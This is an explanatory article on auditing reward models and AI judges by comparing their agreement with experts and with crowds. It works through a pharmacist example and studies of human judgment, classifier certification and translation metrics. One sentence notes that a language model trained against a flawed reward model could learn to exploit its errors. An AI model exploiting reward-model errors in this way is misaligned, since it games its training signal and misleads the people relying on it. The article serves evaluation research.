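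Jha estimates that at least one model would change rank 28% of the time in a ranking of six models, 86% of the time in a ranking of ten, and almost always in a ranking of twenty. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates and that the shifts are independent and normally distributed.

Even a stable ranking would not show that a reward model is reliable. Win rates average over many pairs, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. But best-of-N sampling chooses among the answers to one question, so mistakes on different questions don't offset each other.

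### Three AI judges that lean towards the crowd

Jha then asked three AI models to judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The main comparison uses only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd | Crowd lead in points (95% interval) | Crowd lead on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) | 2.6 |
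| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) | 4.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) | 2.2 |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. But the last column, Jha's planned primary analysis, shows smaller leads, and for two of the judges the interval reaches zero. Swapping the order of the answers also reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge. When only the required output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 items.

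The cause of the lean is unknown. Jha first attributed it to noise in the judges' verdicts, which would have made the lean larger for the more consistent judges, but withdrew the explanation because their lean was smaller. The judges' developers may have trained them on crowd preferences, but Jha had no record of the training data. A judge will also tend to agree more with the group whose labels are less noisy, and Jha doesn't report how often the two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

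Jha tested only prompted judges, not trained reward models, so the results can't show whether training on crowd labels produces a model like Model B.

### Four comparisons that locate the problem

To find out whether a reward model's errors come from the crowd, an auditor needs both crowd and expert labels on the test pairs. The auditor can then compare the model with an expert, the crowd majority with an expert, two experts with each other, and the model with the crowd majority. The first three comparisons should all use one expert's label at a time as the reference.

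Over all 100 pairs, the first three figures for Model B are each 70%, which reveals nothing. The comparisons are more useful on clear pairs:

| Comparison on clear pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a pharmacist | 86.0% | 76.7% |
| Crowd majority with a pharmacist | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Two pharmacists | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Model with crowd majority | 78% to 88% | 100% |

Model A's agreement with the crowd is a range because it depends on how many of its three clear errors the crowd shares.

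The remedy depends on the combination of results. In the next table, agreement with an expert is "low" if it is lower than two experts' agreement with each other, and agreement with the crowd is "low" if it is well below the ceiling for the crowd's own label.

| Model with expert | Crowd majority with expert | Model with crowd majority | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | The model learned the crowd's errors, so it needs expert labels |
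| Low | High | Low | The crowd's labels were good, but the model didn't learn them well |
| Low | Low | Low | The model has errors of its own, so better labels may not be enough |
| High | Low | Low | The model is closer to the experts than its labels were, perhaps because of what it learned before reward training |
| High | High | High | These pairs show no sign of a crowd problem |

High agreement with the crowd is weak evidence by itself that a model learned from it, since crowds and experts agree on most pairs. The most informative pairs are those on which the model contradicts a unanimous expert panel. Model B contradicts a unanimous panel of five pharmacists on about six pairs, and a sixth pharmacist would do so on about five. The crowd majority agrees with Model B on all six, but would agree with the sixth pharmacist on only about one of the five.

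### Two attempts to fill in the comparisons

The summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues provides all four comparisons for a trained reward model, with the researchers serving as the experts. The test pairs were Reddit post summaries, all written by a single language model.

| Comparison | Agreement | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with a researcher | 78.0% | 3.9 |
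| Combined vote of at least three annotators with a researcher | 84.4% | 3.3 |
| Two researchers | 73% | 4 |
| Reward model with one annotator | 70.8% | 1.8 |

Here the crowd's judgments predicted the experts' well. The reward model did about as well as a single annotator, who agreed with a researcher 77.7% of the time. The annotators' combined vote may have done better than the model, but the 6.4-point gap is not much larger than its margin of error.

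This crowd was unusual, however, in that the researchers trained the annotators to agree with them, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. They did so because annotators in an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Pharmacists auditing an ordinary reward model will rarely have trained its annotators.

The same project shows that a reward model can also have a consistent bias that people don't share. Annotators edited summaries to improve them, and the researchers checked how often the reward model and other people preferred the edited versions. Both preferred them about 89% of the time when the edit made the summary longer, but when it made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%. Replacing the crowd with experts wouldn't necessarily fix this bias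 towards length.

For specialist advice, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports three of the four comparisons. In each field, ten experts (dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay users compared pairs of AI answers to 25 questions. The judge was GPT-4, again a prompted language model.

| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
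|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |

This looks like the first pattern in the list of likely meanings, but Szymanski and colleagues don't report how often lay users agreed with experts, so it's unclear what part the crowd played. Every GPT-4 figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that they scored it against one combined label for each of the 25 questions. If so, GPT-4's extra agreement with lay users amounts to four or five questions per field, which is weak evidence despite a reported p-value below 0.0001.

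The experts' explanations are more persuasive. The experts objected to inaccurate or harmful advice that GPT-4 failed to flag. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. Differences like these would push the judge in the same direction on many questions.

### The missing test of trained reward models

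No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored a trained reward model separately against experts and a crowd on the same pairs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) came close in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained reward models on MultiPref, but merged all the votes on each pair into a single proportion. If both experts prefer one answer and both crowdworkers prefer the other, the merged label is an even split, and the model learns that the answers are equally good.

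They then tested the models on two public benchmarks that don't have separate scores for experts and crowds. One version of their method reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a standard Bradley-Terry model. On PPE-P, it scored slightly lower than the standard model (58.2% versus 59.3%). So an improvement on one set of labels may not carry over to another.

Merging experts and crowdworkers also undermines a split by consensus. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which describes a method for training language models on noisy preferences, sorts MultiPref pairs by whether all the annotators agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) also pools the annotators, and classifies about 39% of the pairs as diverging. Under this kind of split, a pair on which both experts oppose both crowdworkers counts as a disagreement. Model B's ten errors would mostly end up among the divided pairs, where an auditor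 is most likely to excuse them. Only the experts' votes should decide which pairs are clear.

Other projects use one group. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tests a storytelling reward model on 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. *LitBench* (2025) tests creative-writing reward models with crowdworkers, who chose the story the model preferred 57% of the time and the one it rejected 41%. Test set names can also mislead. The "Expert" set in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) is named for its sophisticated prompts, drawn from a general preference dataset, not for the people who judged the answers.

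Researchers could run much of the missing test on MultiPref without collecting new labels. They could train one copy of a reward model on the crowdworkers' choices and another on the experts' choices for the same pairs, then score both copies against each group on held-out pairs. If the crowd-trained copy matched the crowd's choices more often than the expert-trained copy did on pairs where the groups disagree, the training labels would be the likely cause. However, MultiPref has only two experts per pair, so splitting the test pairs fairly by expert consensus would require recruiting at least two more experts for those pairs.

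## When is a model that beats individual experts a better judge?

A model that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other predicts an expert's choice better than another expert does, but it isn't necessarily right more often. Better prediction is useful to a hospital that wants to know what a pharmacist would say, while a hospital that wants to know which answer is safe needs accuracy.

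Evidence that a model predicts experts' judgments well may not show that its own judgments are accurate. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and five experts judged each pair. The judge matched an individual expert 68% of the time (95% interval 54% to 80%), while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. Because the experts disagreed so often, the best possible model would match one of them at most 70% of the time. The judge therefore predicted their judgments very well, but nobody measured which reports contained the better science, and the experts may not have known.

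Claims that a model predicts better than people can also fail when the comparison is fair. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) scored AI judges and people against matched baselines on three benchmarks, and people did better overall on all three.

### Models of experts that outdid the experts

An old reason to expect a good predictor of experts to be more accurate than they are is that experts apply sound principles inconsistently, because they get tired, bored or distracted. A formula that captures those principles and applies them the same way every time avoids those errors.

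Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg modeled each psychologist with the weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He fitted these models without using the diagnoses, then checked how well the psychologists and their models predicted the diagnoses.

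| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula using five of the scales | 0.44 |

The models beat 25 of the 29 psychologists they imitated. Even when Goldberg built each model from only a seventh of the cases and tested it on the rest, 79% of the models still beat their psychologists.

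The gain was small because a model also loses something. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

gain = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

R_s is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the model's, and R_e is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of the scales and the diagnosis. G measures how closely predictions made with the psychologist's weights match those made with the best weights. C measures whether the part of the ratings that the model can't reproduce contains useful information about the patient. For the typical psychologist, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.07, which is the gain from consistency. The second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.05, which is the loss from discarding the psychologist's subtler insights. The difference between the terms before rounding is about 0.03.

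Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings improved accuracy more than modelling a typical psychologist did, and a model of the average was slightly less accurate than the average itself. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so modelling could remove little more. A reward model that is more accurate than one pharmacist may therefore still be less accurate than a panel's average.

Later reviews found the same pattern across many tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covered 259 task settings and found that people's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, compared with 0.64 for models of those people. The 0.64 is somewhat inflated because it was calculated from the equation rather than by testing the models on new cases. Many of the tasks were also laboratory exercises in which a weighted sum was the right way to combine the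 information. The models' advantage was smaller when the judges had more expertise.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) focused on realistic tasks, such as predicting bankruptcies or diagnosing heart disease. Models were more accurate than the people they imitated on 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts (95% interval −0.07 to 0.10). A second analysis, which corrected for measurement error, found gains of 0.17 over novices and 0.22 over experts, so the size of the advantage over experts is still uncertain.

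Neural networks can improve on their sources in a similar way. *Transcendence* (2024) describes three chess models, trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The first two could play better than any player they had learned from, but the third could not. The improvement appeared only when a model nearly always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. This works like a majority vote, which filters out individual blunders because different players seldom make the same one. A reward model does much the same when it always picks the higher-scoring answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this depends on the experts' errors being uncorrelated.

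The successful models all imitated the people they then outperformed. A reward model trained on crowd labels imitates the crowd, so by analogy it should beat a typical crowd annotator. Whether it beats a pharmacist depends on how much the crowd knows about medication.

### When the best predictor is wrong

Goldberg's psychologists also shared the mistake of giving the scales the wrong weights. Their average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, but a formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44 and beat the average rating in six of the seven patient samples. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of judges who share misconceptions will reproduce those misconceptions.

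In the running example, the accuracy claim depends on facts that the pharmacists' votes don't contain. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge would get right under different assumptions. The "best predictor" is the perfect model from earlier sections, which always picks the answer most pharmacists prefer.

| | One pharmacist | Model B | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another pharmacist | 70% | 70% | 78% |
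| Right if the popular answer is always correct | 78 | 90 | 100 |
| Right if the profession is wrong on the ten clear pairs where Model B dissents | 70 | 100 | 90 |
| Right if the minority is correct on 16 of the 40 contested pairs | 74.8 | 74 | 84 |
| Right if the minority is correct on all 40 contested pairs | 70 | 50 | 60 |

On the ten pairs where Model B agrees with the crowd, it is either repeating a popular mistake or correcting a professional one. The agreement figures, including its 70% agreement with pharmacists, are the same in both cases. For most medication questions, a popular mistake is far more likely, but that is a judgment about pharmacists and crowds that can't be drawn from agreement scores.

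A minority view can be right because it is based on newer information. For example, four in ten pharmacists might have read a recent safety warning that the other six haven't. If this explained all the contested pairs, the best predictor of pharmacists' choices would be right less often than an ordinary pharmacist, because it would always choose the majority's answer. The minority has to be right on at least 28 of the 40 contested pairs for this to happen.

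AI judges can share an error too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four language models and two clinicians judged whether AI answers showed appropriate uncertainty. On a sample of 50 answers, all four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The paper notes that agreement within a panel establishes reliability, not validity. A fifth model with the same leaning would make the panel more reliable but no more accurate.

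### What 90% agreement can hide

Resnick and colleagues give a short example of how little agreement can say about accuracy. Half of a set of items are positive, and human labels are correct on 90% of the positive items and 90% of the negative ones. A classifier that is right on every item agrees with the labels 90% of the time. But so can a classifier that is right on only 80% of items:

- On the 10% of items with wrong labels, it makes the same mistakes as the labels, so it agrees with all of them.
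- On the 90% with correct labels, it agrees on eight ninths (80% of all items) and is wrong on the rest (10% of all items).

It agrees on 10% + 80% of the items, or 90%. The calculation works for any two-way choice. If labels are wrong on a share w of items, and the classifier repeats the wrong label on a share x, then:

accuracy = agreement + w − 2x

If the majority label is wrong on a share w of pairs, the classifier's accuracy can be as low as its agreement minus w, if it repeats every wrong label, or as high as its agreement plus w, if it repeats none. Model A agrees with the majority of three pharmacists on 76.7% of pairs. If the popular answer is always correct, the three-person majority is wrong on 15.8% of pairs. From these two numbers alone, an auditor could tell only that Model A's accuracy is between 61% and 92%, and it is actually 81%.

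The usual way to narrow the range is to assume that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. Under that assumption, a classifier that agrees 90% of the time with labels that are 90% accurate must be perfect. Resnick and colleagues consider the assumption generally unsafe, because software may rely on different features than people do or process the same features differently. A model trained on human labels can also violate it by learning the labellers' mistakes along with their knowledge.

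In *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, Lehner (2015) first infers the experts' accuracy from their agreement. He then turns the votes on each case into a probability for each answer, and compares the system's choices with those probabilities. In simulations, this method gave roughly correct estimates for systems that were much more accurate than the experts. But it relies on the strong assumptions that experts err independently and that every case is equally difficult.

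The pharmacists violate the second of these assumptions. With three pharmacists, Lehner's method would estimate Model A's accuracy at 81% and Model B's at 79%. If the popular answer is always correct, the true figures are 81% and 90%. The method penalises Model B heavily for contradicting unanimous panels and gives it too little credit for its perfect record on contested pairs.

### Certifying a model without an answer key

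Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, take a more cautious approach. They look for an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, instead of estimating the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

**The annotators' maximum.** Two annotators who are both right must agree, if each question has one right answer. They therefore agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that one annotator is more likely to be right, or at least no less likely, when another is. This is usually reasonable, since some questions are easier than others. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their separate accuracies. For equally accurate annotators, this gives:

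accuracy² ≤ agreement, so accuracy ≤ √agreement

Two pharmacists agree on 70% of pairs, so the average pharmacist can be right on at most √0.70, or 83.7%, of them. If the popular answer were always correct, a pharmacist would be right on 78%, which is within this limit.

The formula that Xu and colleagues prove for annotators of differing accuracy also counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. For three pharmacists, it gives a looser maximum of 89.4%. In practice, they leave self-agreement out. The two versions converge as the panel grows, but the version without self-agreement can be slightly too low for a small panel of experts who differ in accuracy.

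**The model's minimum.** Xu and colleagues next compare the model's choices with the combined label, such as a majority vote. On items where the combined label is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. On items where it is wrong, the model may repeat the error, which counts towards agreement, or find the right answer, which counts towards accuracy. If the model finds the right answer at least as often as it repeats the error, its accuracy is at least as high as its agreement:

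agreement with the combined label ≤ model's accuracy

With two options, the condition is that the model is right at least half the time when the panel is wrong. The 80%-accurate classifier in Resnick and colleagues' example does not meet this condition, because it is never right when the labels are wrong.

Model A agrees with the majority of three pharmacists on 76.7% of pairs, which is below the 83.7% needed for certification. This is not evidence against Model A, because the test can't detect a small lead. If the popular answer is always correct, Model A is right on 81% of pairs and a pharmacist on 78%. Recruiting more pharmacists wouldn't help, since Model A would agree with the majority of all pharmacists on only 81% of pairs.

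With three pharmacists, the test would certify almost nothing. The best predictor of pharmacists matches their majority on 84.2% of pairs, about half a percentage point above the maximum for an individual pharmacist. Both figures come from samples, so Xu and colleagues use a standard inequality to bound the chance that sampling error explains the gap. With a gap this small, reaching 95% confidence would require more than 100,000 pairs.

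### Can a crowd-trained model meet the condition?

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten annotators picked the most common colour in each of 100 pictures of scattered shapes, and the most common shape in each of another 100. Individual annotators were right 83.6% of the time on colour and 54.2% on shape. When the annotators' majority was wrong about the shape, the weaker of two models was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. On colour, both models were right every time the majority was wrong.

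It makes sense that these models passed. They learned to detect objects in computer-generated pictures, and a program then counted the objects. Because they never learned from the annotators' answers, they could not pick up the annotators' mistakes, whereas a reward model trained on human preferences can pick up the mistakes of its annotators.

The condition is easy to meet when the panel's errors are random. If the popular answer is always correct, the majority of three pharmacists is wrong only when at least two of them choose the unpopular answer. Model A is right in 64% of those cases and Model B in 98%.

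The requirement that the model's errors and the panel's have separate causes is much harder to meet when the panel's errors are widely held beliefs. The public gets many of its ideas about medication from pharmacists and doctors. If their advice is out of date, the crowd has probably learned it too, and a reward model trained on the crowd's judgments will prefer it. Experts and crowds may also both be swayed by a confident, well-organised answer.

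Model B can receive a false certificate in this way. It matches the majority of all pharmacists on 90% of pairs, which is above 83.7%. But if the minority is correct on 16 of the 40 contested pairs, Model B is right on 74 pairs, fewer than the average pharmacist's 74.8. We would expect the minority to be correct on 16 if a 60 to 40 split meant that the majority was right 60% of the time.

A larger panel makes this problem worse. With three pharmacists and the same 16 pairs, Model B is right on 48% of the panel's errors, just short of the required half. It is right on none of the errors made by the majority of the whole profession, because a large vote removes the random slips and leaves only the shared mistakes. More annotators made the models easier to certify in the colour and shape experiments, but in an expert audit, extra experts may also make the certificate less trustworthy.

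Xu and colleagues then applied the test to published results on two language tasks. In one, models judged whether a film review was positive or negative. The other was natural language inference, the same kind of sentence-pair task as in *VariErr NLI*.

| Task | Maximum for the average annotator | Model | Model's agreement with the combined label | Confidence that it beats the average annotator |
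|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 93.9% | BERT-large | 94.9% | None |
| Film reviews, two labels | 93.9% | StructBERT | 97.1% | 62% |
| Language inference | 87.9% | OpenAI's 2018 language model | 89.9% | 93% |
| Language inference | 87.9% | SemBERT | 91.9% | 99.99% |

All four models date from 2018 to 2020 and are far behind current ones, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. With five labels for the film reviews, no model came close to the annotators' maximum. The 93% confidence for OpenAI's model also depends on leaving out self-agreement, because including it raises the annotators' maximum to 90.4%, above the model's score.

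The confidence figures cover only sampling error. They depend on the assumption that the models were right often enough when the combined label was wrong, and neither task had an answer key to check this. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of true answers to do so. An auditor can then learn directly how the model behaves on the panel's mistakes, which agreement scores don't show.

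### Translation metrics that outrank people

Machine translation offers the closest real parallel to a reward model that beats its experts. Researchers score translations with automatic metrics and test those metrics against human ratings. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human raters alongside the metrics, using data from 2020 to 2024. The reference was a set of ratings from experienced annotators who had marked individual errors, and the ranking measured how well the metrics and the other human raters matched it. The researchers kept only text for which each set of human ratings came from different people, so that no rater was compared with themselves.

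They measured how well human ratings and metrics rank whole translation systems and different translations of the same passage. The table shows some of their results for the most accurate human ratings and the most accurate metric.

| Test set | Best human, ranking systems | Best metric, ranking systems | Best human, ranking translations | Best metric, ranking translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
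| English to German, 2020 | 96.5% | 86.8% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| English to German, 2023 | 93.5% | 94.5% | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 80.1% | 86.1% | 63.8% | 69.2% |

Human raters did better than the metrics in 2020, but by 2023 and 2024 several metrics matched or beat them. The human ratings for Spanish were at a disadvantage because they came from a quicker method than the reference did. In the 2023 German data, three of the competing sets of human ratings came from the same method as the reference, and the best metrics still ranked individual translations better than all three.

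Proietti and colleagues nevertheless call it premature to claim that metrics have reached human parity. The measure for ranking translations seems to favour scores on a continuous scale, which metrics give and people don't. The 2023 German comparison rested on only 145 passages. The test may also have been too easy. One metric was given the translation without the original, so it could assess fluency but not accuracy. It still did as well as one set of human ratings at ranking systems and better at ranking translations. Its rank doesn't make it a better judge than a bilingual person, because it can't detect mistranslations.

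Their deepest doubt is about the reference ratings, because a metric that agrees with one group of raters better than another group does may be a better evaluator, or may only have learned the first group's habits. They point to an earlier project that got exceptionally high agreement by deliberately fitting a metric to the raters. Doing so does improve the metric's predictions of their ratings, but the metric could still be no better at recognising a good translation.

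Researchers have responded by asking for better human annotations and harder tests. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that progress depends on high-quality annotations from skilled linguists. *Towards better measurement of progress in machine translation* (Proietti, 2026) argues for benchmarks that stay difficult as systems improve.

### Tests that can settle the accuracy claim

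An auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the same votes. There are four practical sources, and they catch different failures.

**Known outcomes.** Some questions eventually get an answer that doesn't depend on a vote. Resnick and colleagues mention radiology, where a biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up confirms whether a tumour was there. Many of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed used such outcomes, for example actual bankruptcies, months of survival or violent acts after admission to hospital. The models' average gain was 0.08 on tasks with objective outcomes and 0.03 on the four tasks where the "truth" was someone's judgment, though the second figure is very imprecise. For medication questions, an auditor can often check an up-to-date drug reference.

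Only the pairs on which the model and an expert disagree can show which is right more often, since on the rest they are both right or both wrong. Model A and a pharmacist disagree on about 28 of the 100 pairs. If the popular answer is always correct, Model A is right on 15.3 of these and the pharmacist on 12.3. An auditor would need about 660 such disagreements, from roughly 2,400 pairs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead this small. Model B and a pharmacist disagree on 30 pairs, and Model B is right on 21 of them. About 47 disagreements would be enough to detect Model B's lead.

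The auditor should also record how serious each error is. On these assumptions, Model B is right on 90 pairs and a pharmacist on 78, so the accuracy claim is true of Model B. But each of its ten errors is one that most pharmacists would catch, and a language model trained against Model B could learn to exploit them. A hospital could reasonably accept the accuracy claim and still refuse to use Model B.

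**Blind adjudication with reasons.** When no outcome is available, the auditor can send the disagreements to senior experts who weren't on the panel. These experts should see the two answers in random order, without learning which one the model chose or how the panel voted, and write down why one is better, citing a source where they can. The reasons make adjudication more than another vote, because they let the auditor distinguish "this dose exceeds the current limit" from a preference for a warmer tone. To estimate how often the model is right overall, the auditor must also include a random sample of pairs on which the model and the panel agree, because both may be wrong.

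No audit of a reward model appears to have done all this. The nearest work is again in translation. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes a study in which a second person reviewed error annotations made by a human or a machine, and corrected, deleted or added to them. The researchers found that this produced better annotations. But the reviewers saw the earlier annotations, which may have influenced them. A second look can change the reference considerably, as it did in *VariErr NLI*.

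An auditor can test a model with planted errors by changing one important detail in a correct answer and checking whether the model scores the original higher. If the answer recommends 200 milligrams, the altered copy might recommend 2,000. Because the auditor introduced the error, no one has to vote on which answer is right. Pharmacists should judge the same pairs, mixed in with ordinary ones, to show how many such errors a careful person would miss.

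Marzena Karpinska and colleagues built a test of this kind for translation metrics in 2022. Proietti and colleagues cite it as evidence that metrics can overlook errors such as a wrong number or gender, even though they rank equally with people on standard tests. For a crowd-trained reward model, the most revealing version would also make the wrong answer longer and more reassuring, since lay readers tend to reward those qualities. A model that passes 60 such pairs without a mistake probably misses fewer than 5% of errors like them, but it could still miss kinds of error that the auditor didn't plant.

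Testing a model on new pairs judged by new experts can reveal whether it has seen the test labels or been fitted to particular raters. A model that had memorised the majority votes of three pharmacists would match their individual votes 85.0% of the time, well above the 78% ceiling. It would match a new pharmacist on the same pairs only 73.8% of the time, and the memorised votes would not help it on new pairs.

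The new experts should come from the population whose judgment matters, because a good score may not carry over to anyone else. Narayanan compared one AI judge with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Random noise among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the gap, since their combined ratings were reliable. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. Someone who only corrected for noise would have accepted both groups as references and missed that they were measuring different things.

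At a 2019 translation competition, human ratings suggested that some systems had matched or surpassed professional translators in three language directions. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) suspected that the evaluators weren't proficient enough, had seen too little of the surrounding text, and may have been misled by a reference translation. When he ran a new evaluation that addressed all three problems, only the claim of parity for English to German held up. Toral tested translation systems, not the metrics that score them, but the weakness he found was in the human ratings. A new panel with the same limitations would probably have repeated the original result.
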